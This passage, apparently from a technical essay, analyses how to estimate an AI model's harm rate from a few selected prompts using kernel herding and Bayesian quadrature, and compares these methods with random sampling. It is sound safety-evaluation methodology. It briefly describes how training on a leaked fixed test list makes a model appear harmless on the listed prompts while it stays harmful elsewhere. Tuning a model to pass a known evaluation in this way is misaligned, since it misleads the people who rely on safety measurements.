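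The reason becomes clear when we read the calculation as statistical inference, which is known as Bayesian quadrature. Before testing, the evaluator treats the harm probabilities as random quantities from a Gaussian process, with a prior mean m for each prompt and with k(x, y) as the covariance between prompts x and y. The harm rate p is their average over the pool, so its variance is a and its covariance with q(xᵢ) is zᵢ. The expected squared error of a weighted sum, after subtracting the prior means, is therefore a − 2wᵀz + wᵀKw. This is the squared MMD again, and the same weights minimise it. Given the results y, the harm rate has a normal posterior distribution with

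mean = m + wᵀ(y − m) and variance = a − wᵀz,

where m is the same for every prompt. As Mahsereci and Karvonen (2026), in *Bayesian Quadrature*, set out, the posterior variance equals the smallest squared worst-case error that any weights can achieve on those prompts.

The missing 0.08 is the weight on the prior mean, and the plain weighted sum assumes that mean is zero. With few tests or a narrow kernel, the prior mean can dominate the estimate. For example, if the kernel treats each prompt as similar only to itself, every weight is 1/N, where N is the size of the pool. For 100 prompts from a pool of 10,000, the weights then sum to 0.01, and the prior mean gets the remaining 0.99. An evaluator who left the prior mean at zero would report a hundredth of the observed rate.

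Huang and colleagues usually take the prior mean from earlier models' results, but in one variant, for a benchmark without such results, they set it to 0.5. That would be a poor choice for rare harm, since the estimate would still be 3.9% after four harmless verdicts on the herded prompts.

A safer option is to treat the prior mean as an unknown constant and estimate it from the same results. Mahsereci and Karvonen give the formula, which adds to each weight a share of whatever is missing:

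w′ = w + (1 − Σwᵢ) K⁻¹1 / (1ᵀK⁻¹1),

where 1 is a list of n ones. These weights always sum to 1. For the four herded prompts they are exactly 0.25 each, so the plain average is already the best rule of this kind. Under the identity kernel they are 1/n, which is also the plain average.

The two readings of the variance imply different likely errors. With the kernel scaled so that k(x, x) = 1, the posterior standard deviation is the MMD itself, while the worst-case bound is the MMD times the norm of q. A function drawn from the Gaussian process has an average squared norm of N on a pool of N prompts, so for 10,000 prompts the bound is about 100 posterior standard deviations. The bound is so much larger because it covers even the pattern of harm that the chosen prompts represent worst.

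### Adding a noise term

So far the weights assume that the evaluator knows q(x) for each tested prompt. With one random response per prompt, the expected squared error gains a term σ²Σwᵢ², where σ² is the variance of the response noise. The best weights become

w = (K + σ²I)⁻¹z.

The extra term penalizes relying heavily on a few verdicts. *Gaussian Processes and Kernel Methods* (2018) shows that the posterior variance at a single point still has a worst-case interpretation in this setting if the kernel includes the noise.

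The table gives the weights for the four herded prompts, both without noise and with noise variance equal to the kernel's variance (σ² = 1). The last column is the estimate when only the prompt from B produces harm.

| Rule | Each prompt from A | B and C | Sum | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.250 | 0.250 | 1 | 25% |
| Prior mean zero, no noise | 0.236 | 0.225 | 0.92 | 22.5% |
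| Prior mean zero, σ² = 1 | 0.152 | 0.113 | 0.53 | 11.3% |
| Unknown mean, with or without noise | 0.250 | 0.250 | 1 | 25% |

Noise makes the choice of prior mean matter far more. With a prior mean of 0.5 and σ² = 1, four harmless verdicts would give an estimate of 24%.

Differences between wordings affect the weights in nearly the same way as response noise. The mixed kernel from earlier gives a share s of the variance to the individual prompt, and in a large pool its weights are almost the same as those with σ² = s/(1 − s). For s = 0.3, this σ² is 0.43, even if the model and judge are deterministic.

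The noise term also makes the calculation more stable. When two tested prompts are nearly identical, K is close to having no inverse, and rounding errors can make the weights very inaccurate. With score features, K has no inverse once the evaluator has tested more prompts than there are independent directions. Mahsereci and Karvonen report that most software adds a constant such as 10⁻⁶ to the diagonal of K by default. This constant prevents numerical failure but is far too small to represent the randomness of a model's responses.

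Mahsereci and Karvonen know of only one substantial analysis of kernel quadrature with noisy results, *On Average-Case Error Bounds for Kernel-Based Bayesian Quadrature* (Cai, Lam and Scarlett, 2022). For Matérn kernels, its method reaches a near-optimal error rate without sampling any point repeatedly, which fits the earlier advice to use responses on new prompts. But the method assumes Gaussian noise, whereas the noise in a verdict of 0 or 1 depends on the harm probability.

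### Choosing prompts with the weights in mind

Herding picks the prompt that most reduces the MMD of an equally weighted set. Sequential Bayesian quadrature picks the one that most reduces the MMD after reweighting, or equivalently the posterior variance. Adding prompt x reduces that variance by

[μ(x) − Σ wᵢ k(x, xᵢ)]² / v(x),

where v(x) is the variance of q(x) that remains after the earlier tests, plus σ² if responses are noisy. The expression in brackets is herding's score with the optimal weights in place of 1/(T + 1). Dividing by v(x) favours prompts whose results the earlier tests already largely predict, provided that they still say as much about the harm rate.

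In the eight-prompt pool, this rule picks from the clusters in the same order as herding. Adding a fifth prompt lowers the MMD from 0.152 to 0.124 with optimal weights, whereas it raised the MMD from 0.158 to 0.164 with equal weights. An extra prompt can never raise the optimally weighted MMD, because the evaluator could always give it a weight of zero.

Weights can also partly compensate for a poor greedy choice. In the earlier pool of three prompts, herding picked the middle prompt and one end, for an MMD of 0.35. Sequential Bayesian quadrature picks the same pair, but its weights of 0.61 and 0.20 reduce the MMD to 0.24. Choosing the two end prompts would still have given a lower MMD of 0.20.

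Huszár and Duvenaud compared the methods on the two-dimensional distribution of 20 clusters that Chen and colleagues had used. Eight weighted points from sequential Bayesian quadrature matched the MMD of 20 equally weighted herded points. To separate the effect of the weights from the effect of the selection, Huszár and Duvenaud also reweighted the herded points. The reweighted points did about as well as the sequential method at first but fell behind as the number of points grew. The methods ranked similarly on functions with narrow bumps and ridges that the kernel did not fit. Those functions were continuous and had only two inputs, so they are a milder test than harmful behaviour that depends on a single word.

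Herding followed by optimal weighting is called weighted kernel herding. Khanna, Hodgkinson and Mahoney (2021), in *Geometric Rates of Convergence for Kernel-based Sampling Algorithms*, prove that its squared MMD, and that of sequential Bayesian quadrature, falls exponentially when the target consists of finitely many points, as a pool does. The bound shrinks as exp(−cn/r), where c is at most 1 and r is the number of prompts needed to reproduce the pool's average profile exactly. Like the 1/n bound for herding, it holds for every pool but is useful for few. For a Gaussian or Matérn kernel on distinct embeddings, r is the size of the pool, so with 300 tests from 10,000 prompts the bound guarantees at best a 3% reduction in the squared MMD from its value before any tests.

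The computation for sequential selection grows with the cube of the number of picks, while herding's grows with the square. Sequentially selecting 300 of 10,000 candidates takes roughly 90 billion basic operations, which is little compared with the computation needed to run long agent tasks.

### Negative weights

The weights can be negative because the derivation doesn't constrain their sign. Suppose an evaluator has tested two prompts whose similarity to each other is 0.98 and whose average similarities to the pool are 0.50 and 0.45. The optimal weights are 1.49 and −1.01, so the estimated harm rate is 149% if only the first prompt produces harm and −101% if only the second does.

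The weights make sense if harm varies smoothly across prompts, as the kernel implies. A small difference between the results of two almost identical prompts would then show which way harm is changing, and the rule extrapolates from it to the rest of the pool. But each verdict is either 0 or 1, so when near-duplicates get different verdicts, the difference is always 1.

Karvonen and colleagues use the sum of the absolute weights to measure how much errors can affect an estimate. Here the sum is 2.5, so if each verdict's harm probability were off by 0.1, the estimate could be off by 0.25, compared with 0.1 for a plain average. Karvonen and colleagues also prove that all weights are positive when the points are locally optimal, but only for one-dimensional inputs and certain kernels, including the Gaussian. No such theorem covers embeddings with hundreds of dimensions. The evaluator can compute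 the weights before running the model and check for large or negative ones.

A realistic noise term often removes the negative weights. In this example, both weights are positive for any σ² above about 0.09, and with σ² = 1 they are 0.18 and 0.13.

Alternatively, the evaluator can require weights that are at least zero and sum to 1, which keeps the estimate between 0 and 1. In the two-prompt example, the best such rule gives the typical prompt a weight of 1 and the other a weight of 0, so testing the other prompt adds nothing to the estimate. Choosing the prompts and the positive weights together is more efficient. *Positively Weighted Kernel Quadrature via Subsampling* (Hayakawa, Oberhauser and Lyons, 2021) does this in three steps.

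1. Choose n − 1 functions that approximate the kernel's function space well, for example combinations of similarities to a set of landmark prompts.
2. Compute the average of each function over the pool.
3. Find n prompts, with weights that are at least zero and sum to 1, that reproduce all n − 1 averages exactly.

Carathéodory's theorem guarantees that step 3 has a solution. To find one, an algorithm divides the pool into groups, replaces each group by its average, discards about half the groups while preserving the overall average, and repeats the process on what remains.

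Positive weights also limit the error when q lies outside the kernel's function space. If some function g in the space is within ε of q on every prompt, the error is at most ‖g‖ × MMD + 2ε. With unrestricted weights, the 2ε term becomes (1 + Σ|wᵢ|)ε, which has no fixed limit. Hayakawa and colleagues came close to the best known error rates in experiments on standard problems, but they concede that the guarantee for the version that works with any kernel is "far from competitive".

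### Verdicts of 0 and 1

A Gaussian process allows any value, including negative harm probabilities. This affects the posterior interval more than the estimate. The interval can include negative rates, as the usual interval for a random sample does when harms are few. But the expected squared error of a weighted sum depends only on means and covariances, so when those are right, the weights are optimal among all weighted sums, even if the harm probabilities are far from Gaussian.

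One alternative is a probit model, which passes a Gaussian process f through the normal distribution function Φ, so that q(x) = Φ(f(x)) always lies between 0 and 1. The posterior no longer has an exact formula, so *Big Batch Bayesian Active Learning by Considering Predictive Probabilities* (2025) treats the posterior of f as Gaussian and then computes the covariance between the probabilities for any two prompts. The paper uses these covariances to choose training data, but averaging them over all pairs in the pool would also give the variance of the harm rate.

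The approximation in *Improving Active Learning with a Bayesian Representation of Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) replaces σ²I with a matrix W⁻¹. W measures how sharply each verdict constrains f, and it depends on the results. With a logistic function instead of Φ, the entry of W for a prompt is q(1 − q), where q is the prompt's fitted probability. A fitted probability of 0.01 gives a noise variance of about 101 on the scale of f, compared with 4 for a probability of 0.5. Another harmless verdict on a prompt that already looks safe therefore adds little information about exactly how safe it is.

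Huang and colleagues kept the Gaussian model because its formulas are exact and easy to update. They tried a binary classifier, which often gave larger errors, but they consider the choice between the two open. They also tried rounding each prompt's predicted score to 0 or 1 before averaging. Rounding works badly when harm is rare, because the estimate would be zero for a pool in which every prompt has a 5% chance of producing harm.

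If the judge grades responses on a scale, as suggested earlier for rare harms, the evaluator can model the grade instead. *Algorithms and Scientific Software for Quasi-Monte Carlo, Fast Gaussian Process Regression* (2025) takes this approach to system failures, which it defines as a simulated quantity crossing a threshold. The estimated harm rate would be the probability that a prompt's grade exceeds the threshold for harm, averaged over the pool. This estimate depends on whether the model of the grades describes the extreme ones correctly.

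### What the posterior variance leaves out

If the kernel and noise level are fixed, the variance a − wᵀz does not depend on the results y. The evaluator can therefore choose every prompt in advance, as with herding, but cannot use the variance to detect a bad kernel.

With the same four herded prompts, a prior mean of zero and two harmful prompts in the pool of eight, the true rate is 25%, but the estimate depends on which two are harmful. It is 22.5% if they are the two in B, 47% if they are the two tested prompts from A, and zero if they are the two untested ones. The posterior standard deviation is 0.152 in all three cases.

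Like the MMD, the posterior variance shrinks if the evaluator makes the kernel wider. Raising the similarity within clusters from 0.8 to 0.99 reduces the posterior standard deviation from 0.152 to 0.035. With score features from 15 earlier models and no noise term, the variance reaches zero after at most 14 suitably chosen prompts, however large the pool is. This happens because the calculation assumes that the new model's results differ from the average only in ways that the earlier models' results already did.

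### Re-fitting the kernel to the results

The results can affect the variance if the evaluator uses them to adjust the kernel. Mahsereci and Karvonen call such fitting "essential" if the variance is to measure uncertainty. The simplest adjustment multiplies the kernel by a constant, for which the maximum-likelihood estimate without noise is

(1/n)(y − m)ᵀK⁻¹(y − m).

The posterior variance is multiplied by the same constant. For the four herded prompts with a prior mean of zero, the constant is 0.25 if only the prompt from B produces harm, and the posterior standard deviation becomes 0.076. If only one of the two prompts from A produces harm, the constant rises to 0.69 and the standard deviation to 0.127, because similar prompts have conflicting results. If none of the four produces harm, the constant is zero, and the posterior puts all its probability on a harm rate of zero. Re-fitting therefore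 fails in the same way as the standard error of a random sample, which is also zero when no verdict is harmful.

Fitting the bandwidth is riskier, because a single verdict can have far too much influence under a Gaussian model. Suppose a pilot of 50 unrelated pairs of neighbours produces one harmful verdict, on a prompt whose neighbour is harmless. If we fit the constant each time and leave out noise, the Gaussian likelihood favours a kernel that gives neighbours zero similarity over one that gives them 0.8 by about 100 billion to one. A binary model with a harm rate of 1% favours a correlation of zero between neighbours over one of 0.8 by only about 3 to 1.

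Re-fitting the kernel can also make the variance rise as tests accumulate, since a new result may show that harm varies more sharply than earlier results suggested. If the evaluator also uses the re-fitted kernel to choose the next prompts, the choice depends on the results so far, and an early mistake about which prompts are alike can lead later tests away from the prompts that would reveal it. Mahsereci and Karvonen recommend starting with a reasonably large set of points chosen without the statistical model. For an evaluator, this set could be a random pilot.

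## How the estimate fails when harm is not smooth

With a fixed kernel, neither the MMD nor the posterior variance can show that the kernel is wrong about which prompts are alike. If it is wrong, the estimate's error depends on whether the tested prompts happen to include the harmful ones.

### One set of picks, four patterns of harm

Herding picked A1, B1, C1 and A2 from the eight-prompt pool, with an MMD of 0.158. For four patterns of harm, the table compares the plain average of the verdicts on those four prompts with the true rate.

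| Harmful prompts | True rate | Estimate | Kernel norm of q | Error bound | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1, B2 | 25% | 25% | 1.05 | 0.167 | 0 |
| B2, C2 | 25% | 0% | 2.36 | 0.373 | 0.25 |
| B1, C1 | 25% | 50% | 2.36 | 0.373 | 0.25 |
| A3, A4, B2, C2 | 50% | 0% | 3.29 | 0.521 | 0.50 |

The second and third patterns have the same norm and the same bound, but their errors have opposite signs, so an evaluator who knew the norm exactly still could not tell whether to raise or lower the estimate. In the last pattern, the model is harmful on exactly the prompts that nobody tested. Subtracting 1/2 from q lowers the norm for this pattern to 3.16 and the bound to exactly 0.50, so this is the worst case the error inequality allows.

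*The Trio Identity for Quasi-Monte Carlo Error* (Hickernell, 2017) turns the inequality into an equation by adding a third factor. The error equals the function's variation (here its norm) times the points' discrepancy (here the MMD) times the confounding, a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely the function lines up with the gaps in the sample. Its absolute value is 0 in the first row, 0.67 in the second and third, and 1 in the last once we subtract the constant. The evaluator cannot compute the confounding because it depends on the untested prompts.

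Two harmful prompts among eight can fall in 28 ways. With these four picks, the estimate is 25%, the correct rate, in 16 of them, 0% in 6 and 50% in 6. A random draw of four prompts gives the same three results in the same proportions, whichever two prompts are harmful. So if harm had nothing to do with the clusters, herding would on average be as accurate as random sampling. But unlike with random sampling, the evaluator would have no valid way to say how large the error might be.

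### What a fixed set of prompts cannot rule out

Suppose a deterministic rule selects n prompts from a pool of N, and the model is harmless on all of them. A second model could behave identically on those n prompts but be harmful on some or all of the rest. The rule would select the same prompts and the evaluator would see the same verdicts, so the results are compatible with any harm rate from 0 to 1 − n/N. With 100 prompts from a pool of 10,000, the harm rate could be as high as 99%.

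Choosing each prompt based on earlier verdicts doesn't help, because identical verdicts lead to identical choices. Changing the formula for the estimate doesn't help much either. *Approximation of Functions* (Krieg and Ullrich, 2026) describes the best response to incomplete data as a guess in the middle of all the possibilities compatible with the data. Here, that means reporting 49.5% after 100 harmless verdicts, which limits the worst possible error to 49.5 percentage points.

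No deterministic method can do better in the worst case. Heinrich and Novak's *Optimal Summation and Integration by Deterministic, Randomized, and Quantum Algorithms* shows that when a deterministic method estimates the average of N numbers between −1 and 1 from n of them, the smallest achievable worst-case error is (N − n)/N. Harm probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so the limit for them is half as large, (N − n)/(2N). The rule that reaches this limit assigns every untested prompt a harm probability of 0.5. Bayesian quadrature does the same when its prior mean is 0.5 and its kernel treats each prompt as similar only to itself.

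Random sampling avoids this limit. For any fixed pattern of harm, the variance of the estimate is at most p(1 − p)/n, and p(1 − p) is never more than 1/4. The standard error is therefore at most

1/(2√n),

or 5 points for 100 prompts, whatever the harm function looks like. Heinrich and Novak also give the smallest worst-case error that any randomised method can achieve, which is 4.5 points for 100 prompts from 10,000. The method that achieves it pulls the estimate towards 50% and would report 4.5% after 100 harmless verdicts, so it is a poor choice when harm is rare.

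The two results are compatible because they assume a different order of events. The deterministic limit allows an adversary to choose the function after seeing the points, while random sampling draws the points after the function is fixed (Owen, 2026, *Randomized quasi-Monte Carlo integration*).

Developers don't normally tailor a model's behaviour to a test list, so it would be absurd to infer a harm rate near 99% from 100 harmless verdicts. But if a fixed list leaks and a developer trains a model on it, the model may become harmless on the listed prompts and remain harmful on others, as in the last row of the table. This becomes more plausible the more often evaluators reuse a herded list. A random sample drawn after training ends avoids this problem.

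### The classical theorems and the functions they cover

The pool argument is a simple case of a theorem that Bakhvalov proved in 1959. The theorem covers functions on a d-dimensional cube whose values and partial derivatives up to order k all lie between −1 and 1. For this class, the smallest worst-case error that a deterministic method can achieve falls as n^(−k/d). *Some Results on the Complexity of Numerical Integration* (Novak, 2014) outlines the proof that no deterministic method does better.

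1. Construct 2n small bumps in separate regions of the cube, low enough that adding them up with any choice of plus and minus signs gives a function in the class. Each bump can have an integral of at least c × n^(−k/d − 1), where c depends on k and d.
2. A method that tests n points can touch at most n bumps, so at least n remain untouched.
3. Compare the sum of all the bumps with the same sum after reversing n untouched ones. The two functions agree at every tested point, so the method gives both the same estimate.
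4. Their averages differ by at least 2n × c × n^(−k/d − 1) = 2c × n^(−k/d). The estimate is therefore wrong by at least half of this for one of them.

Each untested prompt in a pool acts as a bump, and its height has no limit unless we assume smoothness. The table lists the classes for which Novak, and Heinrich and Novak, state results. The rates omit constants, except in the first row.

| Functions covered | Best deterministic error | Best randomised error |
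|---|---|---|
| Any values from 0 to 1 on N items | (N − n)/(2N) | at most 1/(2√n) |
| Derivatives up to order k bounded, on a d-dimensional cube | n^(−k/d) | n^(−k/d − 1/2) |
| Hölder class: k continuous derivatives, with the k-th changing by at most distance^α | n^(−(k+α)/d) | n^(−(k+α)/d − 1/2) |
| Sobolev class: derivatives up to order k bounded in average size (p-th power, with p ≥ 2 and kp > d) | n^(−k/d) | n^(−k/d − 1/2) |

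For each of the three smooth classes, the error of the best randomised method shrinks faster than that of the best deterministic one, by a factor of 1/√n. A method can therefore exploit both smoothness and randomness, as the randomised designs discussed later aim to do.

For classes of functions that are convex and symmetric around zero, Novak adds that choosing points adaptively cannot lower the best deterministic worst-case error, and that some function that is zero at every tested point produces an error as large as any other in the class. Harm probabilities form such a class after we subtract 1/2. Functions that take only the values 0 and 1 do not form a convex class, because the average of two of them can take the value 1/2, but the pool argument applies to them directly.

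### When each prompt resembles only itself

The identity kernel makes no assumption about which prompts behave alike, and the error inequality then becomes very weak.

1. The table of similarities is the identity matrix, so ‖q‖² is the sum of q(x)² over the pool. If every q(x) is 0 or 1, this equals pN.
2. The squared MMD of any n distinct prompts is, as before, 1/n − 1/N = (N − n)/(nN).
3. Multiplying the two and taking the square root gives

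|p̂ − p| ≤ √(p(N − n)/n).

For a harm rate of 1%, a pool of 10,000 prompts and 100 tests, the bound is 0.995, which guarantees only that the estimate is within 99.5 percentage points of the true rate. Subtracting the constant p from q before taking the norm lowers the bound to √(p(1 − p)(N − n)/n), or 0.99. The error can be this large, because a selection rule could happen to pick exactly the 100 harmful prompts, which would give an estimate of 100%.

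For a plain average of verdicts that are all 0 or 1, the actual error equals this second bound multiplied by a correlation:

p̂ − p = ρ × √((N − n)/n) × √(p(1 − p)),

where ρ is the correlation, across the pool, between being selected and being harmful. It takes the place of Hickernell's confounding here. Under random sampling, ρ averages zero and is typically about 1/√(N − 1) in size, which is 0.01 for this pool and gives an error of about one percentage point.

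A deterministic rule does not control ρ in this way, and a correlation of −0.0101 is enough for the sample to miss every harmful prompt in the example. No pilot of a few hundred prompts could detect a correlation that small. Such a correlation could arise if the model mishandles mainly unusual requests, because herding selects the most typical prompts first.

### Harm that is rougher than the kernel assumes

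Most kernels fall between these extremes, because they are partly right about which prompts behave alike. Kanagawa, Sriperumbudur and Fukumizu (2018), in *Convergence Analysis of Deterministic Kernel-Based Quadrature Rules in Misspecified Settings*, study kernels that assume more smoothness than the function has. The kernel assumes r derivatives and the function has only s of them. If the MMD falls as n^(−b), the error can still fall as

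n^(−bs/r),

provided that either the weights or the spacing of the points meets a condition.

The result requires the absolute values of the weights to add up to no more than some constant, however large n becomes. Equal weights always satisfy this condition, so the result covers kernel herding. If the sum grows as n^c instead, the error bound worsens by a factor of n^(c(r−s)/r).

The proof replaces the rough function q with a smoother function g from the kernel's function space, then bounds the total error by the error on g plus the error from the replacement. With equal weights, this is the earlier bound ‖g‖ × MMD + 2ε, where ε is the largest difference between g and q. A closer fit to q reduces ε but increases the norm of g, and the best balance between the two gives the rate above.

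For kernel quadrature with unrestricted weights, the condition concerns the distance between the two closest points. Suppose the points lie on a line and the kernel assumes the function has two derivatives, but it has only one. If the points are evenly spaced, the guaranteed error falls as 1/n. If they come in close pairs, with a gap within each pair that shrinks as 1/n², the bound does not fall at all. Such pairs cause no problem when the kernel assumes the correct smoothness, and the paper's simulations are consistent with this. Kanagawa and colleagues therefore advise against placing points very close together. This gives evaluators a reason to avoid unrestricted weights when the tested prompts include near-duplicates.

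These rates can be slower than the 1/√n rate of random sampling. The only general guarantee for herding on continuous domains with common kernels is b = 1/2. If the function has half the assumed number of derivatives, the error is guaranteed to fall only as n^(−1/4). Ignoring constants, that is 0.24 for 300 points, compared with 0.058 for a random sample.

*Convergence guarantees for kernel-based quadrature rules in misspecified settings* (Kanagawa, Sriperumbudur and Fukumizu, 2016) proves a similar result for random points, stated without derivatives. A number θ between 0 and 1 describes how close the function is to belonging to the kernel's function space, and θ = 1 if it does belong. If the MMD falls as n^(−b) and the squared weights add up to about 1/n, the error falls as n^(−θb).

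This version is closer to what an evaluator needs, because its proof uses the average difference between g and q instead of the largest. Suppose a kernel predicts the outcome well for 99% of prompts, while the other 1% have the opposite verdict to their neighbours. A smooth function g can fit the 99% and be wrong on the rest, and on average those exceptions make up only 1% of a random sample. A deterministic set might consist largely of them, so its guarantee must use the largest difference, which is close to 1.

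### From continuous spaces to prompts

The theorems that assume derivatives apply only partly to prompts. The 2018 results require at least one bounded, continuous derivative, and a function that jumps from 0 to 1 has no derivative at the jump. The older standard inequality of quasi-Monte Carlo integration also gives no finite error bound when a function's variation is unbounded. According to Owen, this is generally the case for functions that take only the values 0 and 1 in two or more dimensions, unless the boundary between the two values runs parallel to the axes.

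Treating harm as a probability, q, doesn't solve the problem. A pool of prompts is discrete, so q has no derivatives on it. The error depends on how much q changes between neighbouring prompts, which appears in the convergence rates only as part of a constant. The rates also describe what happens as n grows without limit, whereas an evaluator with a pool of 10,000 prompts has zero error, apart from response noise, after testing them all.

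The lower limits are also weaker for prompts. Bakhvalov's proof can put a bump in any gap between tested points, but a bump changes a pool's harm rate only if the pool has untested prompts in that gap. If a pool consists of 50 groups of near-copies, and the outcome is the same for every prompt in a group, then testing one prompt per group and weighting each result by the group's size gives the exact harm rate, in any number of dimensions.

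Where these rates apply, the number of dimensions, d, matters most. For functions with s derivatives, the best deterministic rate is n^(−s/d), which beats the 1/√n of random sampling only if s is greater than d/2. With 300-dimensional embeddings, the harm function would need more than 150 derivatives for a deterministic method to have the better rate. Real prompts may occupy a part of that space with far fewer dimensions, and Novak (2014) mentions results for fractals in which, under suitable conditions, the fractal's dimension replaces d. But even in ten dimensions, the rate for a function with one derivative is n^(−1/10). At that rate, going from one point to 300 reduces the error by less than half.

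The inequality with g and ε holds exactly for prompts, since it uses only a list of values and a table of similarities. But when two nearly identical prompts have opposite outcomes, either ε or the norm of g must be large. If g is smooth enough to give both prompts nearly the same value, it must be wrong by about 1/2 on at least one of them. The term 2ε is then about 1, which makes the bound useless.

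### Twenty harmful prompts in a pool of 10,000

An estimate can also miss harm that is smooth. Suppose that 20 prompts in a pool of 10,000 always produce harm and the rest are safe, so the harm rate is 0.2%. The 20 harmful prompts have a similarity of 0.95 to each other and zero to everything else. The kernel groups them correctly, and the norm of q is only 1.02.

The cluster makes up only 0.2% of the prompts, so its proportional share of a set of n is 0.002n, which reaches one prompt only at n = 500. If all the other prompts were alike, herding would first pick from the cluster at about the 250th step, and competition from other kinds of prompt can delay that pick further. A herded set of 100 can therefore contain none of the cluster's 20 prompts. If it misses them, repeating the selection will miss them again, and an evaluator who tests ten models on the same list can overlook the same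 harm in all ten.

The MMD barely changes when a herded set leaves out the whole cluster, so it can't be used to detect the omission. Leaving out the cluster adds about 0.000004 to the squared MMD. For a herded set with an MMD of 0.05, the squared MMD is 0.0025, so the omission accounts for less than 0.2% of it.

A random sample of 100 also misses all 20 prompts 82% of the time, but ten independent samples of 100 would all miss them only about 13% of the time. A random sample with no harmful response gives a 95% upper limit of about 3% on the rate of harmful responses, by the 3/n rule. The herded set gives no such limit without an assumption about the norm. Even if the evaluator knew that the norm was 1.02, an MMD of 0.05 would give an upper limit of 5.1%.

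The herded estimate is still the more accurate of the two. It is always off by 0.2 percentage points, while the random sample's estimate has a standard error of 0.44 points. When the random sample includes a harmful prompt, the estimate is at least 1%, five times the true rate. An evaluator who cares only about average squared error should therefore prefer the herded set here, but one who has to tell others how high the rate could be, or who wants some chance of discovering the harm, should prefer the random sample.

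If the 20 harmful prompts are instead scattered through the pool, each with a similarity of 0.95 to a harmless prompt, the harm rate is the same but the norm is at least 14. With an MMD of 0.05, the error bound is at least 0.7, more than 300 times the harm rate.

### High dimension and near-duplicates

In many dimensions, a kernel can behave almost like the identity kernel even when its functions are extremely smooth. Novak (2023), in *Optimal Algorithms for Numerical Integration*, gives an example on the d-dimensional cube. The functions are sums of products, with one factor for each coordinate, which is a constant, a sine or a cosine of that coordinate. They are all infinitely differentiable. Yet for functions of norm 1, the squared worst-case error of any method that tests n points is at least

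1 − n/2^d.

With 300 points in 20 dimensions, this is 0.9997, compared with 1 for an evaluator who tests nothing. When there are many dimensions, a narrow dip in a function adds almost nothing to its norm, so a function can average nearly 1 and still be zero at all 300 tested points. If we rescale this kernel so that each point has similarity 1 to itself, the average similarity between two points is about one in a million.

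Text kernels with a wide bandwidth don't have such low similarities, but they can have a related problem. If every pair of different prompts has the same similarity c, every set of n distinct prompts has the same squared MMD, (1 − c)(1/n − 1/N). This is nearly the case when most prompts' embeddings are about equally far apart, and herding can then improve on a random draw only through the few pairs that are closer than the rest.

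Quasi-Monte Carlo methods can work well even in high dimensions. Owen recounts that researchers in the 1990s applied them very successfully to financial problems with 360 variables. A later analysis of a similar problem found that the effects of single variables, added together, accounted for 99.96% of the variance, so covering each variable evenly was nearly all that mattered. Harm might be this simple if it depended mainly on the separate effects of, say, a request's topic and its grammatical form. But whether a request is dangerous often depends on a combination of features, such as a particular chemical together with an intention to misuse it. A sample can cover each feature evenly and still miss such combinations.

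Near-duplicates cause another problem, because a few tested prompts stand in for many untested ones. If 400 of the 10,000 prompts are rewordings of one request, herding gives them about 4 places in a set of 100. Four verdicts are more than enough if the model treats all the rewordings alike. But if changing one word can change whether the model behaves harmfully, the four verdicts are only a sample from a mixed group. The posterior variance is then too small, because it is calculated as if those four verdicts almost fully determined the results for the whole group.

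### How each failure shows

Some of these failures leave traces in the results. Others look exactly like a successful evaluation until someone tests more prompts.

| Failure | What the evaluator sees | What can expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Similar prompts have opposite outcomes | A small MMD and a plausible estimate | Replacing each tested prompt with its nearest untested neighbour changes the estimate |
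| A small harmful cluster is missed | No harm, however often the selection is repeated | A larger random sample |
| The model has been trained on the list | Less harm than expected | A higher rate on fresh random prompts |
| High dimension makes all sets tie | An MMD close to that of a random set | The MMD itself, before any testing |
| Near-duplicates upset the weights | Large or negative weights, or a rate below 0% or above 100% | Leaving out one prompt changes the estimate sharply |

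The neighbour test works well on the eight-prompt pool. When B2 and C2 are harmful, the herded set gives an estimate of 0%, and the four prompts it left out give 50%. In a large pool with rare harm, both sets may show no harm. Random sampling also needs many prompts in that case, about 1,400 for a 95% chance of including at least one from the cluster of 20.

Owen mentions a common fallback for deterministic rules, which is to use the difference between the estimates from n and 2n points as a measure of the error. This is easy with a herded list, because its first 50 prompts are themselves a herded set. But if the first 100 prompts all miss the harmful cluster, the estimates from 50 and 100 prompts are both zero, and so is the apparent error.

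## What comparisons with random sampling have found

Experiments can show whether a few hundred selected prompts give a more accurate estimate than a few hundred random ones, which theory does not settle. Once researchers have a model's results on every item in a pool, they can select n items by each method and compare the estimates with the pool's true rate. These comparisons measure only the subsampling error, not whether the pool resembles real use.

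### Herding test items for classifiers

Xu, Yu and Sra (2019), in *Towards Efficient Evaluation of Risk via Herding*, used herding to choose which items people should label when estimating how often a classifier is wrong. They assumed that the classifier's loss has a fixed value on each item and belongs to the kernel's function space, and concluded that the estimate's error falls as 1/n. This conclusion also requires the margin that, as Bach and colleagues had shown, many common kernels lack on continuous data.

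Xu and colleagues' most relevant experiment used MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images. The classifier's loss on each image was 0 if it was right and 1 if it was wrong, which makes it binary, like a judge's verdict. They drew 3,000 test images at random, used herding to select 100 of them, and repeated this with fresh draws because herding always selects the same images from the same pool. The herded images gave a smaller error than the same number of random ones, although the error fell slightly more slowly than 1/n, where n is the number of images selected.

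Herding did worse than random sampling on artificial data with many dimensions. The points filled a cube evenly, and the task was to estimate the average of their distances from one corner, divided by the square root of the number of dimensions. In 30 dimensions, 100 herded points gave a larger error than 100 random ones. Adding dimensions increased herding's error but reduced the error of random sampling.

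When Xu and colleagues set half of the 30 coordinates to zero, herding again had lower error than random sampling. As they let those coordinates vary more, herding's error grew slowly up to about half of the full range, then faster. So the number of directions in which the data vary matters more than the number of coordinates. MNIST images have 784 pixels but vary in far fewer ways, which may be why herding worked on them. Prompt embeddings could behave like the MNIST images or like the 30-coordinate data.

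Herding also did much worse after common normalisations of the data, such as shifting the points to centre on zero or stretching them by a factor of about 3.5 to give each coordinate a variance of 1. Shifting would not change the picks with a Gaussian or Matérn kernel, since these kernels depend only on the distances between points, but stretching would, because it is equivalent to changing the bandwidth.

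### ProEval's tests

ProEval, by Huang and colleagues, has the most detailed comparison for language models, but it uses Bayesian quadrature instead of herding. It tested 16 models on nine datasets, with pools of 700 to 2,000 items and a budget of 1% of each pool (7 to 20 items).

Four of the datasets concern safety. DICES contains conversations with a chatbot, DIVE contains images generated from text, Jigsaw contains online comments, and ToxicChat contains exchanges between users and an AI system. In all four, the model under test labels each item, and a failure is a label that disagrees with the human one. The results therefore concern how often a model misjudges harm, not how often it behaves harmfully, and similarity may predict one better than the other.

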